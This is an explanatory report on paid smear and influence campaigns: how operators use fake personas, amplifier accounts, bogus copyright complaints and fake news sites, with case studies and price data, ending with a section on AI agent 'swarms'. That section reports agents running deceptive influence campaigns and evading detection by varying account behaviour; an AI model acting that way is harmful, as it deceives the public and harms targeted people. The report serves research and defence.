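# Smear campaigns for hire and what AI agents change about their cost

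## How a smear-for-hire operation works

A smear campaign is an organised attempt to ruin someone's reputation, and some firms run such campaigns for money. Governments buy them, and a business with a rival or a person with a grudge can too. Al-Monitor (2024), covering a lawsuit over one campaign, described a booming industry of "disinformation-for-hire" enterprises that plant false stories for governments and other paying clients.

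A smear-for-hire operation is a paid campaign to damage a named target's reputation while hiding from the public who is paying and who is really speaking. The allegations may be true or false. An operator runs the campaign for the client, often through personas, which are invented identities used to run fake accounts or sign articles. In many campaigns, a firm or lawyer acts as an intermediary, passing the client's order to the operator.

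Researchers mostly study influence operations, a broader category than smear campaigns. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines them as efforts to sway public or political debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. A smear on one person is a small example. Most of the published evidence concerns elections and foreign policy, so conclusions about attacks on private people are usually inferred from it.

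### Where the boundaries lie

Public relations firms also take money to change what people think of someone, and they can use harsh tactics, but they differ from smear-for-hire operations in disclosing whom they work for. The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) requires its members to reveal the sponsors they represent, counts failure to do so as improper conduct, and has a standing advisory against front groups that conceal their backers.

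Opposition research means digging up damaging material on a rival, and it is common in ordinary politics. It becomes a smear when someone circulates the material while hiding where it came from. One borderline case is British. Labour Together, a think tank that helped Keir Starmer into power, paid the lobbying firm APCO £36,000 to look into the "backgrounds and motivations" of two Sunday Times journalists who had reported on undeclared donations. *Keir Starmer Allies Funded Smear Campaign Against Journalists* (Carroll, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the 58-page report contained false and deeply personal claims, and that the aim was to discredit the story by tying it to Russia. *McSweeney's think tank paid PR firm to investigate journalists* (Sharife and Geoghegan) reports, based on documents, that APCO was also hired to find out who the journalists' sources were. The case involves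 payment and named targets, but whether it counts as a smear depends on who was supposed to read the report and whether they would have known who paid for it.

Journalism can do a person more damage than a smear campaign, but a newspaper publishes under its own name, checks its stories, and can be sued if they are wrong. Smear operators want their claims to look like journalism without having to check them.

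Hackers for hire sell access to someone's mailbox or phone. That access can supply material for a smear, and some sellers offer both services. Team Jorge, a covert group that undercover reporters approached as customers, appears to have broken into officials' Telegram and Gmail accounts while also running networks of fake accounts, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*. An extortionist asks the target to pay for silence, whereas in a smear for hire a third party pays for the attack, and the target may never receive a demand.

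A smear-for-hire operation can spread a true story. Suppose a builder once lost a lawsuit, and a competitor pays someone to post about it from forty fake accounts. This is still a smear-for-hire operation, because readers believe they are hearing from forty strangers rather than one competitor. Accuracy may even make the smear more effective. Nimmo observed that most of the influence operations that provoke resignations or policy changes rely on hacked but genuine documents.

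*Influence for Hire in Africa* (Cornelissen, Findlay and Scholtz, 2026) describes political campaigns in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa that rely less on automated accounts than on ordinary users, who post from their own profiles in return for grocery vouchers, phone data or a few dollars. These campaigns are harder to classify because the accounts are authentic and only the sponsor is hidden, but they also fall within the definition when they attack a named person.

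### The stages of a campaign

The clearest account of the whole sequence comes from a test purchase described in Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence*. Analysts at the threat-intelligence company invented a firm. In 2019, they posed as a competitor with a grudge against it and hired a seller on a Russian-language criminal forum to ruin its reputation. The job took less than a month.

After receiving the order, the seller answered many questions, showed samples of earlier work, agreed the objectives and took payment. Bigger jobs involve more paperwork. In the African campaigns, the client writes a brief that sets out objectives, audiences, a timetable and deliverables, and brokers circulate it to influencers, who opt in or decline. Hazim Nada, a commodities trader, alleges in a complaint reported by Swissinfo that Alp Services, a Swiss private intelligence company, drew up an action plan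 promising to "seriously damage, if not destroy, the reputation and viability" of groups with links to the Muslim Brotherhood. Nada says he has never had anything to do with the Brotherhood. *Analysing Multidisciplinary Approaches to Fight Large-Scale Digital Influence Operations* (Arroyo, Mata Milla and colleagues, 2025) lists different forms of payment, including monthly subscriptions for access to controlled accounts and a percentage of the client's winnings, for instance when the client has bet on a company's share price falling and then pays for bad news about it.

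Research on the target comes next. In the test purchase the target firm did not exist, so the seller had no public record to twist and had to make everything up. With a real target, research can be a large part of the service. *Abu Dhabi Secrets*, by the EIC network of European news organisations, describes how Alp Services sent the intelligence services of the United Arab Emirates the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations in 18 countries, labelling them as part of a Brotherhood network.

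The next step is to write the allegation. The forum seller's team drafted several articles accusing the invented firm of manipulating employees by putting them in compromising situations. The drafts stopped just short of alleging a crime, but they would probably have left readers thinking the firm was disreputable and its staff disposable. The client reviewed them before publication, complained about some clumsy English, and quickly got corrections. The seller claimed to employ journalists, editors, translators, search-engine specialists and hackers. That may be partly salesmanship, but it is roughly the labour such a campaign uses.

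Placement means getting the allegation published where it looks independent. The forum seller put its articles on several media sites and also offered, unprompted, to file a complaint accusing the firm of human trafficking. According to Nada's complaint, Alp Services commissioned articles and blog posts, edited Wikipedia entries, and sent tips under false names to World-Check, a compliance database that his company's banks used. Arroyo and colleagues note that Wikipedia editors catch most deceptions quickly, but a small number survive for a long time and collect many views. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that shared opinion pieces from legitimate news sites, some signed by people who did not exist and some by real people who had not written them.

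Fake accounts make the placed article look like something people are talking about. The forum seller used one layer of accounts to post links and a second to repost them, and befriended residents of the country where the target supposedly did business. It expected to create a few thousand accounts for such a job, because platforms would ban most of them. Meta found a similar division of labour in an Iranian political network. Its main "creator" personas had jobs and backstories, including a political scientist and a cartoonist, while cruder "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented. The crudest operations rely on volume. Truthout's *Israeli Firm Accused of Launching Smear Campaigns During US, European Elections* (2026) recounted that French investigators had linked the Israeli firm BlackCore to hundreds of fake accounts that posted more than 1,400 comments against Scotland's first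 minister and his party.

The operation ends with a report to the client. In the African campaigns, each participant sends in screenshots as proof of work and receives the money by mobile payment. The screenshots show the client that the posting happened. It is much harder to show that anyone now thinks worse of the target, and operators have little reason to look into it. Former employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm", recalled a fixation on numbers of posts, comments, likes and retweets.

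### What the client gets from an intermediary

An intermediary is partly an ordinary contractor. It already has fake accounts and knows which bloggers take money, while a client who wants a campaign next month has neither the accounts nor the contacts. It can also make the payment hard to trace. Team Jorge's salesman told undercover reporters posing as intermediaries that money might travel through a French nongovernmental organisation, a law firm in Dubai or Islamic schools. In the Nada case, the contracting party on paper was an Abu Dhabi research company, which the complaint alleges was a front for the Emirati state.

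Clients are mainly paying for deniability. According to Deccan Herald, some contractors, when caught, have claimed that they acted without the client's knowledge or only to win future business. Such claims are hard for outsiders to disprove. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project for tracking disinformation, compares the arrangement to hiring mercenaries, because the client gets the results while someone else takes the blame. It also calls the process information laundering, because a story's origin becomes harder to see as it passes through private firms, fake accounts and proxy outlets, and the story starts to look local and spontaneous.

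An operation can also hide its client from its own staff. *IRA in Ghana*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, examined a supposed human rights organisation in Ghana that posted to Black American audiences on behalf of people with ties to the Internet Research Agency. Some of the staff seem not to have known whom they were working for. Employees in that position cannot name the client, but they still carry the legal risk. In this case, police in Ghana raided the office.

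### How investigators classify and measure campaigns

Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour covers networks of accounts that work together and use false identities to mislead people about who is behind them. Its investigators judge behaviour rather than content, so forty fake accounts spreading a story about a builder break the rule even if the story is true. One person lying about the builder under a real name does not break it, although the post may break another rule. The rule is harder to apply to people who are paid to post from their own profiles, because their identities are real and only the payment is hidden.

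Nimmo's Breakout Scale is the usual tool for judging how much a network mattered. Outsiders can seldom measure impact directly, because they don't know what the operators wanted. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency covertly organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, against some 60 counter-protesters, and nobody got hurt. Without knowing the agency's aim, nobody can tell whether that was a success. As many as 126 million Facebook users could have seen the agency's content between 2015 and 2017, which shows that the operation was big but not whether it changed any minds.

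Nimmo therefore tracks breakouts, which investigators can observe. A breakout occurs when a message spreads from where operators planted it into a community that had not seen it.

| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017: 15,000 tweets in a few minutes, then nothing within hours |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
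| Three | Several platforms, several breakouts | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the message | An Iranian fake website whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | A policy response, some other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee, after which its chair resigned |

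A category describes an operation's potential impact at one moment, so it can rise or fall over time. An operation reaches Category Five if a politician repeats its planted claim in a debate, even if everyone rejects the claim. Hostile coverage also counts as breakout, because a debunking can spread a story to people who had never heard it.

The scale suits campaigns that need a large audience, but *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it falls short for those that don't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reached a similar view in April 2025, after shutting down a business that ran fake personas for political clients. It called for additional ways to assess operations that build relationships and become part of communities. Both arguments concern political campaigns, but they seem to apply more strongly to a smear against one person,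 where the client may care about only three or four readers.

Most public knowledge of these networks comes from takedown reports, in which a platform or an AI company describes a network it has removed. These reports are good evidence of a network's methods and size. Meta reported that the Iranian network had 8 Facebook accounts, 2 Pages and 294 Instagram accounts, and that about 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles. It reported no spending on advertisements. Meta also found negligible engagement from authentic communities, so the follower count is weak evidence of a real audience.

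Meta acknowledges that it sees only its own services, and this network had started on X in 2024. A takedown may not end an operation, and the Iranian operators soon returned with cheaper, more hastily made accounts that did little except comment. A platform also cannot see any fee paid for a campaign unless the money was spent on advertisements there. Counts of accounts and posts do not measure a campaign's effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines influence strictly, as a change in behaviour measured against what would probably have happened without the campaign, a comparison that takedown reports do not contain.

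Meta's March 2026 report doesn't show whether private smears are rare on Facebook or just rarely found. All eight networks in it came from Iran, Pakistan, Russia or China, and the two that Meta examined at length were pushing state politics.

### Agents and open-weight models

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file store or an email account, so that it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. When a chatbot is asked for a hostile article, it only returns the text, and a person has to decide where to post it, post it, see what happens and ask for the next piece. An agent does these steps itself with little supervision, using the result of each to choose the next. This affects the cost of a smear campaign because the work consists largely of small chores, each of which depends on the one before.

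An operation can use a lot of AI without using agents. The operators of one network, which Meta attributed to the media wing of Pakistan's military, used AI to identify targets, write polished posts in English and Urdu, and generate video of journalists who did not exist. As Meta describes it, people ran the campaign and used AI tools for individual tasks.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where nobody can look for abuse and close accounts as a maker can when the model stays on its servers. For example, after Meta shared its findings on one Russian network with OpenAI, OpenAI investigated and removed the network from its services.

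### An invented case: the contractor

A woman owns a small building firm and bids for a public contract to repair a town's schools. The council will decide in a month. A rival bidder, who expects to lose on price and track record, pays a consultant to have her smeared until the decision. The rival is the client, the consultant is the intermediary, and the operator is a freelancer whom the rival never meets.

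The freelancer reads up on her, finds an old dispute with a supplier, and turns it into an article alleging that she cheats subcontractors, under an invented journalist's byline. A blog that passes for local news publishes it. A few dozen fake accounts, some posing as former employees, post the link in the town's online groups, and one persona emails it to the council. At the end of the month, the consultant sends the rival a folder of screenshots.

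The campaign only needs to reach the few officials who score the bids, and perhaps her bank. On the Breakout Scale, it stays at Category One or Two as long as the town doesn't notice it. If the council drops her bid because of the article, a literal reading of "some other form of concrete action" would move the campaign straight to Category Six, even if no newspaper or celebrity had picked it up. An investigator could record that jump only by learning why the council rejected her bid.

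## Firms on record: services, clients and prices

The builder in that example would probably never learn who wrote the article about her, and real targets seldom do either. The public record of this trade therefore rests on a handful of firms that somebody exposed. Reporters posing as customers recorded Team Jorge's sales pitch. Facebook found Archimedes Group's accounts on its own network, a leak opened Eliminalia's files, and a French government agency traced a set of fake websites back towards BlackCore. How a firm was exposed limits what anyone can know about it. An undercover reporter hears a price but rarely a client's name, whereas leaked files can contain hundreds of names. An investigator who starts from fake accounts may never find out who paid, or how much.

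### Team Jorge

Team Jorge was a group of Israeli operators who sold election interference. Its leader called himself "Jorge", and reporters identified him as Tal Hanan, a former special forces explosives expert who headed a registered security company. In 2022 three journalists, from Radio France, Haaretz and TheMarker, reached him through a string of intermediaries, saying they represented somebody who wanted to postpone an election in Chad. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes three online meetings and then a visit that December to his office in the Israeli town of Modi'in, though the journalists never bought a campaign.

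Hanan told the reporters that he had worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successfully. He named no clients, and nobody has confirmed the claim. The reporters could check AIMS, his software for running fake accounts. They asked him to get a hashtag trending that announced the death of Emmanuel, an emu famous on the internet that summer. He agreed, and by following the accounts that spread the rumour, they found others under the same control. OCCRP counts more than 1,700 Twitter accounts in 21 campaigns, far fewer than the 30,000 profiles Hanan had claimed to have.

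At least two of the campaigns targeted businessmen rather than politicians. In 2020 the avatars attacked George Chang, a Hong Kong businessman with port interests in Panama. They also praised Alexander Zingman, a businessman close to the president of Belarus, and some of them attacked his rival Vitaly Fishman. Fishman won a defamation suit in the United States, and journalists used the case to identify 35 more avatars. Zingman's lawyer said that his client had never worked with disinformation companies and had himself been the victim of such a scheme. In most of these cases, the reporters could not identify the client.

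Hanan said that an avatar had used an Amazon account to send sex toys to the home of a client's political rival so that the rival's wife would suspect an affair, and that his team then leaked the story. He had a sales motive for telling this story, and there is no independent evidence that it happened.

Hanan's claim to reach French television held up better. He played the reporters a clip from the news channel BFM TV about sanctions hurting yacht builders in Monaco. When the journalists took it to the channel, its managers suspended the presenter because the item did not fit the channel's editorial line. The presenter said he had followed a lobbyist's suggestions. The lobbyist confirmed working on the subject but would not name his client. He added that orders pass through intermediaries who often don't know the final client either. Both men denied that the presenter had taken money. A source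 familiar with the trade told Andrzejewski that such a favour could be worth about €3,000.

The quoted fees were far larger. Hanan gave €15 million as his going rate for a presidential campaign and was willing to take the Chad job, with only two months left, for at least €6 million. In 2015 he had sent Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, a brochure that priced the first eight weeks of groundwork at $160,000, plus $40,000 for travel. Andrzejewski notes that this was much lower, though it covered only a preparatory phase. Hanan's 2017 offer for Kenya was rejected over price, but the talks seem to have continued, so his figures look like opening bids.

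Hanan denied any wrongdoing. Several men who had appeared in the meetings said they had no connection with Team Jorge. Five weeks after publication, Canada's intelligence service, CSIS, circulated a secret brief, *Team Jorge Offers Covert Cyber-Enabled Influence Activities for Hire* (2023). The brief assessed what the journalists had already revealed, so it provides little independent confirmation.

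### Archimedes Group

In May 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, Pages, groups and events that it attributed to Archimedes Group, a commercial firm in Israel, and banned the firm from its services. About 2.8 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The network's operators had posed as local people and news organisations. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an unofficial compilation of Facebook's takedowns, lists Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia among the targets, along with Latin America and South-East Asia.

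The Digital Forensic Research Lab, a unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, looked at the Pages and found a Nigerian one that mocked the presidential candidate Atiku Abubakar. Another Page seemed to support him. The researchers suspected that the operators were using it to gather his supporters so they could later show them hostile material.

Facebook put the network's advertising at about $812,000 between December 2012 and April 2019, paid in Brazilian reais, Israeli shekels and US dollars. This is what the operator spent, not what it charged. If the firm made money, its clients must have paid more than that in total, but Facebook named no client and could not see the fees or anything the firm did outside its platforms.

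### Eliminalia

Eliminalia, a company in Barcelona, mostly sold the removal of unwelcome information about its clients rather than attacks on other people. In February 2023 Forbidden Stories, the journalists' consortium that had coordinated the Team Jorge investigation, published findings from almost 50,000 leaked internal documents. The files covered around 1,500 clients, including people whom courts had convicted, or prosecutors had accused, of fraud, money laundering and drug offences.

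Eliminalia had two main techniques. In the first, an employee copied a damaging news story onto another website and gave the copy an earlier date, so that the company could complain that the original infringed the copy's copyright. American copyright law shields web hosts and search engines from liability if they act quickly on such complaints, so a true story could vanish from search results without anyone checking whether it was true. The second technique was to push critical coverage further down the results by filling a network of fake news sites with harmless or flattering items containing the client's name. Qurium, a Swedish organisation that hosts and defends independent media, counted about 600 sites in that network.

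Whether this counts as smear-for-hire depends on the job. Burying a story doesn't directly damage anyone's reputation. A false copyright complaint comes closer, because it accuses a named journalist of theft and hides the real complainant. A firm that can use 600 fake news sites to promote bland articles about a client could also, without much change, use them to promote hostile articles about the client's competitor.

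### BlackCore and the French candidates

BlackCore, an Israeli firm, is the most recent of these cases, and officials have described it cautiously. On 13 May 2026 Reuters reported that French authorities suspected the firm of running an online smear campaign against three mayoral candidates from La France Insoumise (LFI), a hard-left party with strongly pro-Palestinian positions. On 11 June Viginum, the French government service that tracks foreign digital interference, published a technical report on the operation, which it named Rokh Solis.

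Viginum had found four websites, all registered between 9 and 19 February 2026, about a month before the vote. One was made to look like the blog of a former aide to Sébastien Delogu, the candidate in Marseille, and accused Delogu of rape. Another carried a letter, supposedly from Delogu, offering a calendar of photographs of himself, some of them nude, to raise money for Gaza. A third accused François Piquemal, in Toulouse, of child abuse, among other things. The material about David Guiraud, in Roubaix, was milder and consisted of Facebook pages about his views on Israel and Hamas. Viginum classes the material as manifestly inaccurate or misleading.

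In February, the operators attacking Piquemal created a Facebook page that impersonated Enfance et Partage, a French child-protection charity founded in 1977. The page linked to the charity's website and phone number and reposted its messages for a week. Then it published three posts about an alleged judicial investigation into Piquemal. About 1,900 accounts followed the page, all of which looked fake, and the three posts got no reactions.

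Most of the amplification was also fake. About 500 Facebook pages, many of them supposed beauty pages with no followers, liked the invented aide's first post on the day it appeared. Her X account had 416 followers, 403 of them dating from that same day. A few days later, only 13 were left. Just after midnight on 6 March, at least 21 accounts posted the same link under one of Piquemal's posts within about a minute. Viginum also found leaflets with a QR code leading to the blog stuck up in five places in Marseille.

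Besides attacking individuals, the operators staged a quarrel. One of their websites posed as a voting guide for Muslims and listed 108 left-wing candidates, most of them from LFI, as friends of religious law. The operators paid a content-placement service to get an article promoting the guide onto established sites, including the Associated Press's. An invented Catholic nationalist movement then warned the public about the guide. Because the list didn't accuse candidates of anything specific, they would have found it hard to rebut.

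Viginum judged that the whole operation had very little visibility online. Le Monde wrote about it on 9 March, and most of the central fake accounts soon disappeared. The candidates' results don't help much in judging its effect. According to Blast's *Comment Elnet a tenté d’étouffer des candidats LFI pendant les municipales*, Guiraud won, Piquemal lost a run-off to the sitting mayor, and Delogu dropped out after the first round.

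### Who was behind it

The operators' mistakes led the investigators to BlackCore. Image files on one site had Hebrew characters in their names. One of the TikTok accounts appeared to be in Israel, and someone had uploaded a screenshot of the site administrator's desktop to the fake blog, apparently by accident. One page misspelled Delogu's name in its contact details. Other technical traces then pointed to BlackCore, whose marketing described methods much like those in the French campaign.

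BlackCore's part in the French campaign is still only suspected. Viginum calls an Israeli company the probable origin of the campaigns in one heading of its report, but in the summary it says only that BlackCore's methods resemble those observed. BlackCore does not seem to be registered as a company in Israel. Its servers and software overlap with those of several other Israeli technology firms, and Viginum could not work out who had done what.

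No one has identified a sponsor. At the June press conference, Viginum's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, could not name "the sponsor or sponsors, if indeed they exist", Stargardter reported for Reuters. Blast's headline blames ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation whose posts some of the same fake accounts had been sharing. Fake accounts can repost anybody without permission, and Viginum, which recorded the overlap, drew no conclusion about who had paid.

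BlackCore, which had called itself an "elite influence, cyber, and technology company", did not answer repeated requests for comment from Reuters and took down its website and LinkedIn page after the questions began. The Israeli embassy in Paris said Israel had no intention of interfering in French politics and was waiting for details of the French findings so that it could investigate. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, a lawyer for one of the deputies had already filed a criminal complaint in Marseille on 18 May for defamation, online harassment, identity theft and other offences.

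Commercial operators and known pro-Russian groups were both active in that election. Viginum's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told the think tank IRIS (2026) that the pro-Russian groups ran two of the four foreign interference operations against the municipal vote.

### Scotland, New York and Togo

Brillant said the same methods also seemed to have been used in operations in Angola, Togo, Scotland and New York. The evidence varies considerably between these places, and only in Scotland was a named politician clearly attacked.

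Viginum counted at least 256 fake accounts behind the 1,400 or so comments in Scotland mentioned earlier. The accounts left 652 of the comments under posts by John Swinney, the first minister, 338 under those of his Scottish National Party (SNP) and 112 under those of the first minister's official account. Swinney has called the situation in Gaza a humanitarian catastrophe. The election involved was the Scottish parliamentary election of 7 May 2026. Reports differ on this, and Viginum refers only to the latest elections there, but the comments came in four bursts between 6 January and 8 May 2026. The last council elections were in 2022 and the next are due in 2027.

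These accounts mostly commented on lifestyle posts and cryptocurrency. They had also promoted Sadaqah Palestine, a nonexistent charity for Palestinians. Libération's *BlackCore avant l’opération anti-LFI, une fausse ONG d’aide à la Palestine*, an investigation with Haaretz, describes the charity's donation page, whose purpose nobody has explained. The mixture of topics suggests that someone kept a general pool of commenters and directed them at a politician when a job required it.

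The evidence of a smear campaign in New York is thin. Several of the fake French accounts joined neighbourhood Facebook groups in the city in October 2025, shortly before the mayoral election. Two of them shared posts by Andrew Cuomo, who was running as an independent. Brillant did not say who the target was, and Viginum documents no attack on the winner, Zohran Mamdani.

There is no known target in Togo either. Viginum found a TikTok account, apparently run from Israel, that promoted the opening of an Israeli hospital in Togo. A customer connected to the same infrastructure had also ordered AI-generated videos that seemed intended for Togolese or Gabonese viewers.

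### The Angolan training course

Angola is the only place where BlackCore has a likely customer. The firm's website had a section on a plan for Angola, and Viginum inferred that the firm had dealt directly with the government. Viginum also found 48 fake accounts with Portuguese-sounding names that boosted government announcements and the ruling party, the MPLA. A few commented in French by mistake.

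*BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes a training programme for Angolan government employees that included launching an influence operation under supervision. Antipov (2026) reports in *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис*, a summary on a Russian security news site, that the trainees learned storytelling, copywriting and how to manage traffic, then ran real campaigns and reviewed the results. The course began on 19 January 2026 and lasted more than 14 weeks, so it was still running in late April, a few weeks before Reuters exposed the firm.

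They worked mainly through an invented news page called Agita News. Personas shared its posts in Facebook groups, and a spreadsheet listed each post's date, the groups to share it in and the personas attached to it. The Citizen Lab confirmed with high confidence that two of the five names in the spreadsheet were fake. One post got nearly 200,000 views. Some of the deceptive posts drew about 20,000 reactions, and a few drew nearly 50,000. These figures are far higher than any in the French campaign, although some of the reactions may have come from the firm's own accounts.

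The researchers could not identify BlackCore's staff or the trainees, and they had no direct confirmation that the course took place. They rated it highly likely because an internal report matched real accounts and pages. They could not reach the firm before publishing.

Such a course teaches customers to run campaigns themselves. After the fourteenth week, the trainees could in principle attack a local critic without BlackCore's knowledge, and there would be no contract to leak. Nothing published so far suggests that they did.

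### What whole campaigns have cost

Viginum's report gives no prices for BlackCore. The best figures come from Recorded Future's 2019 experiment, described earlier, because the analysts actually paid. They hired two sellers independently, one to praise an invented company for $1,850 and the other to try to ruin it for $4,200.

In *The Fake News Machine* (2017), Lion Gu, Vladimir Kropotov and Fyodor Yarochkin of the Japanese security company Trend Micro collected price lists from underground and semi-legal online markets in several languages. They then added up the prices of the services a client would need. A four-week campaign to discredit a journalist, with a new false story each week and a large quantity of bought likes and traffic, came to $55,000. Provoking a street protest came to $200,000, and swaying a decision such as an election came to $400,000. The researchers worked out these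 totals from advertised prices, and nobody bought the packages.

At the bottom of the market, sellers pay each participant a small amount. In a 2021 investigation for the Mozilla Foundation, influencers in Kenya told Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo that they earned $10 to $15 for taking part in campaigns, and some received retainers of about $250 a month. The vouchers and phone data in the campaigns that Cornelissen and colleagues studied were also payments at this level. A few people earn much more. Before Nigeria's 2023 election, a party insider told the BBC that his side had paid one influencer up to 20 million naira, about $43,000 at the official rate.

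| Year | What the money was for | Amount | Quoted or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Team Jorge: eight weeks of research and preparation | $160,000, plus $40,000 travel | Quoted (Andrzejewski) |
| 2017 | Discrediting a journalist for four weeks | $55,000 | Estimate from price lists (Trend Micro) |
| 2019 | Praising an invented company | $1,850 | Paid (Recorded Future) |
| 2019 | Attacking the same company | $4,200 | Paid (Recorded Future) |
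| 2021 | One Kenyan influencer's part in a campaign | $10 to $15 | Paid, by the influencers' account (Mozilla) |
| 2022 | Team Jorge: a presidential campaign | €15 million; €6 million at short notice | Quoted (OCCRP) |
| 2023 | One leading Nigerian influencer | Up to 20 million naira | Paid, by an insider's account (BBC) |

Team Jorge's lowest quote for Chad was about 1,400 times what Recorded Future paid for its smear, treating the euro and the dollar as equal, which they nearly were in the summer of 2022. Some of that gap reflects the work, as Hanan was offering hacked mailboxes and claimed a staff of about a hundred. The customer probably explains some of it too. The supposed client in Chad wanted an election delayed to protect business interests, and a seller who knows that will charge according to what the delay is worth.

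The two relevant prices for a smear on one person are $4,200 and $55,000, which differ by a factor of 13, and neither quite fits. The $4,200 campaign targeted a company that did not exist, so there was no lawyer or supporter to defend it or complain to the platforms. The $55,000 price is for a campaign aimed at a mass audience, which a client would not need in order to make a builder lose a school contract. A real job of that kind might well cost a few thousand dollars, but that estimate is extrapolated from a single purchase made seven years ago.

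State-backed operations are not commercial sales, but their budgets help put the highest prices in context. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* reports, from leaked documents, that a Russian network working in several countries on more than one continent budgeted nearly $7.3 million for ten months of 2024. Team Jorge wanted almost as much for two months in one country. In Angola, according to Defence24's *Russian influence operation exposed in Angola*, prosecutors allege that a group of Russians paid local journalists and experts more than $24,000 in total for favourable content. The defendants said they were planning a cultural centre. Compared with these budgets, Hanan's price looks more like an offer to a rich and desperate customer than a normal rate.

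### What the exposures miss

Investigators find the operators who slip up. Hanan deleted a message he had sent from a hacked account, but only on the sender's side, so reporters were able to find the recipient and confirm the break-in. BlackCore's suspected operators left Hebrew file names behind and uploaded a picture of their own screen. A more careful firm would be missing from this record, and might also be better at smearing people. But leaks can expose competent firms too. Leaks exposed Eliminalia and Alp Services, the Swiss firm in Hazim Nada's complaint.

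Sellers also inflate what they have. Hanan presented another company's products after removing its logo from the slides. BlackCore claimed 1,600 avatars in one document, according to Viginum, and several thousand accounts on its commercial website, according to Antipov. The 32 reactions to its only LinkedIn post came from a network of fake accounts. Reporters counted 1,700 Team Jorge accounts, but they could include only those they had linked to known campaigns. The true number lies somewhere between 1,700 and Hanan's figure of 30,000, and there is no good way to narrow it down.

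Whether an attack gets recorded also depends on the target. A government agency was watching the French candidates' election, and a consortium of more than a hundred journalists investigated Team Jorge. Nobody comparable watches for attacks on a dentist or a small contractor, so this record would contain few of them even if they made up most of the trade. The record may also overstate Israel's share of the trade. Three of the four firms are Israeli, but two of the three reporters who met Hanan worked for Israeli newspapers, and reporters tend to find what is near them. Researchers at Oxford had counted 65 firms openly offering governments help with influencing elections, and that count leaves out firms that don't advertise.

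The largest gap in the record is who the clients are. These investigations identified hardly any paying clients apart from the Angolan government, which was probably a customer of BlackCore, and the people named in Eliminalia's files. Cheaper labour matters much more to business rivals with a few thousand dollars than to politicians with millions to spend, so it would be useful to know which group most clients belong to.

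## Three views of what AI agents change

Researchers disagree about whether agents will bring many more small clients into this trade. Some think smears were expensive because of the human labour involved, so agents will let anyone with a grudge afford an attack on an ordinary person. Others reply that the hard part has always been getting people to notice and believe a smear, not writing it. A third group argues that agents mainly change who can run a campaign and how well the client can hide. These can be called the labour, attention and market views, though few people hold any of them in a pure form.

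Nearly all of this argument is about politics, and some of it gets stronger and some weaker when the target is a private person.

### The labour view

In January 2026 the journal Science published *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning by 22 authors about "swarms" of AI agents. The paper starts from the limits of campaigns that people run by hand, such as the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter in 2016. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this reflects the "cost, cadence, and iteration limits" of human operators. Staff need wages, can post only so often, and are slow to learn which messages work and adjust the others.

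Relying on human labour also made operators easier to detect, because someone who has to run many accounts quickly will copy and paste. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) describes older bot farms as labour-intensive, with repetitive patterns that researchers and platforms could spot.

A swarm is a set of AI-controlled agents that pursue a shared goal while each keeps its own identity and memory. The agents vary their tone, adjust to replies, work across several platforms and need very little supervision. Schroeder and colleagues think one person could run thousands of personas this way. Troll farm workers had to remember what a persona had claimed last week and notice when a joke was working better than an accusation. Agents keep a record of what they have claimed, and they could try many versions of a message at once, read the reactions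 and spread the most successful one. They would also be harder to catch, because detection generally depends on finding accounts that behave too much alike to be independent, and agents can give each account its own slang and posting hours.

Agents can already do some of this. Luca Luceri, whose team at the University of Southern California modelled networks of propaganda agents, called coordination among such agents "already technically possible" in USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026). In September, The New York Times's *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on social media. With minimal human help, the agents opened fake accounts and filled them with false posts. The campaigns were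 crude, but agents handled every stage.

Cheaper campaigns could mean more victims. Schroeder and colleagues expect that swarms can "cheaply unleash coordinated synthetic harassment" against politicians, dissidents, academics, whistleblowers and journalists, using personas that adjust to the target's replies. The target may withdraw from public life before anyone works out that the critics are machines.

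Everyone on that list has some sort of public voice. The case that ordinary people will also become targets rests on an economic argument, which the Science article does not spell out. Suppose the rival bidder in the school-repairs example would make $20,000 from the contract and thinks a smear would raise the chance of winning it by ten percentage points. The smear is then worth about $2,000 to the rival, who would refuse to pay the $4,200 that Recorded Future paid for its test campaign but might well pay $400. Small disputes are much more common than big ones, so a fall in price could bring in a lot of new clients. An early study, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), similarly predicted a larger and more diverse group of propagandists. Still, fear of getting caught and ordinary decency hold many people back at any price.

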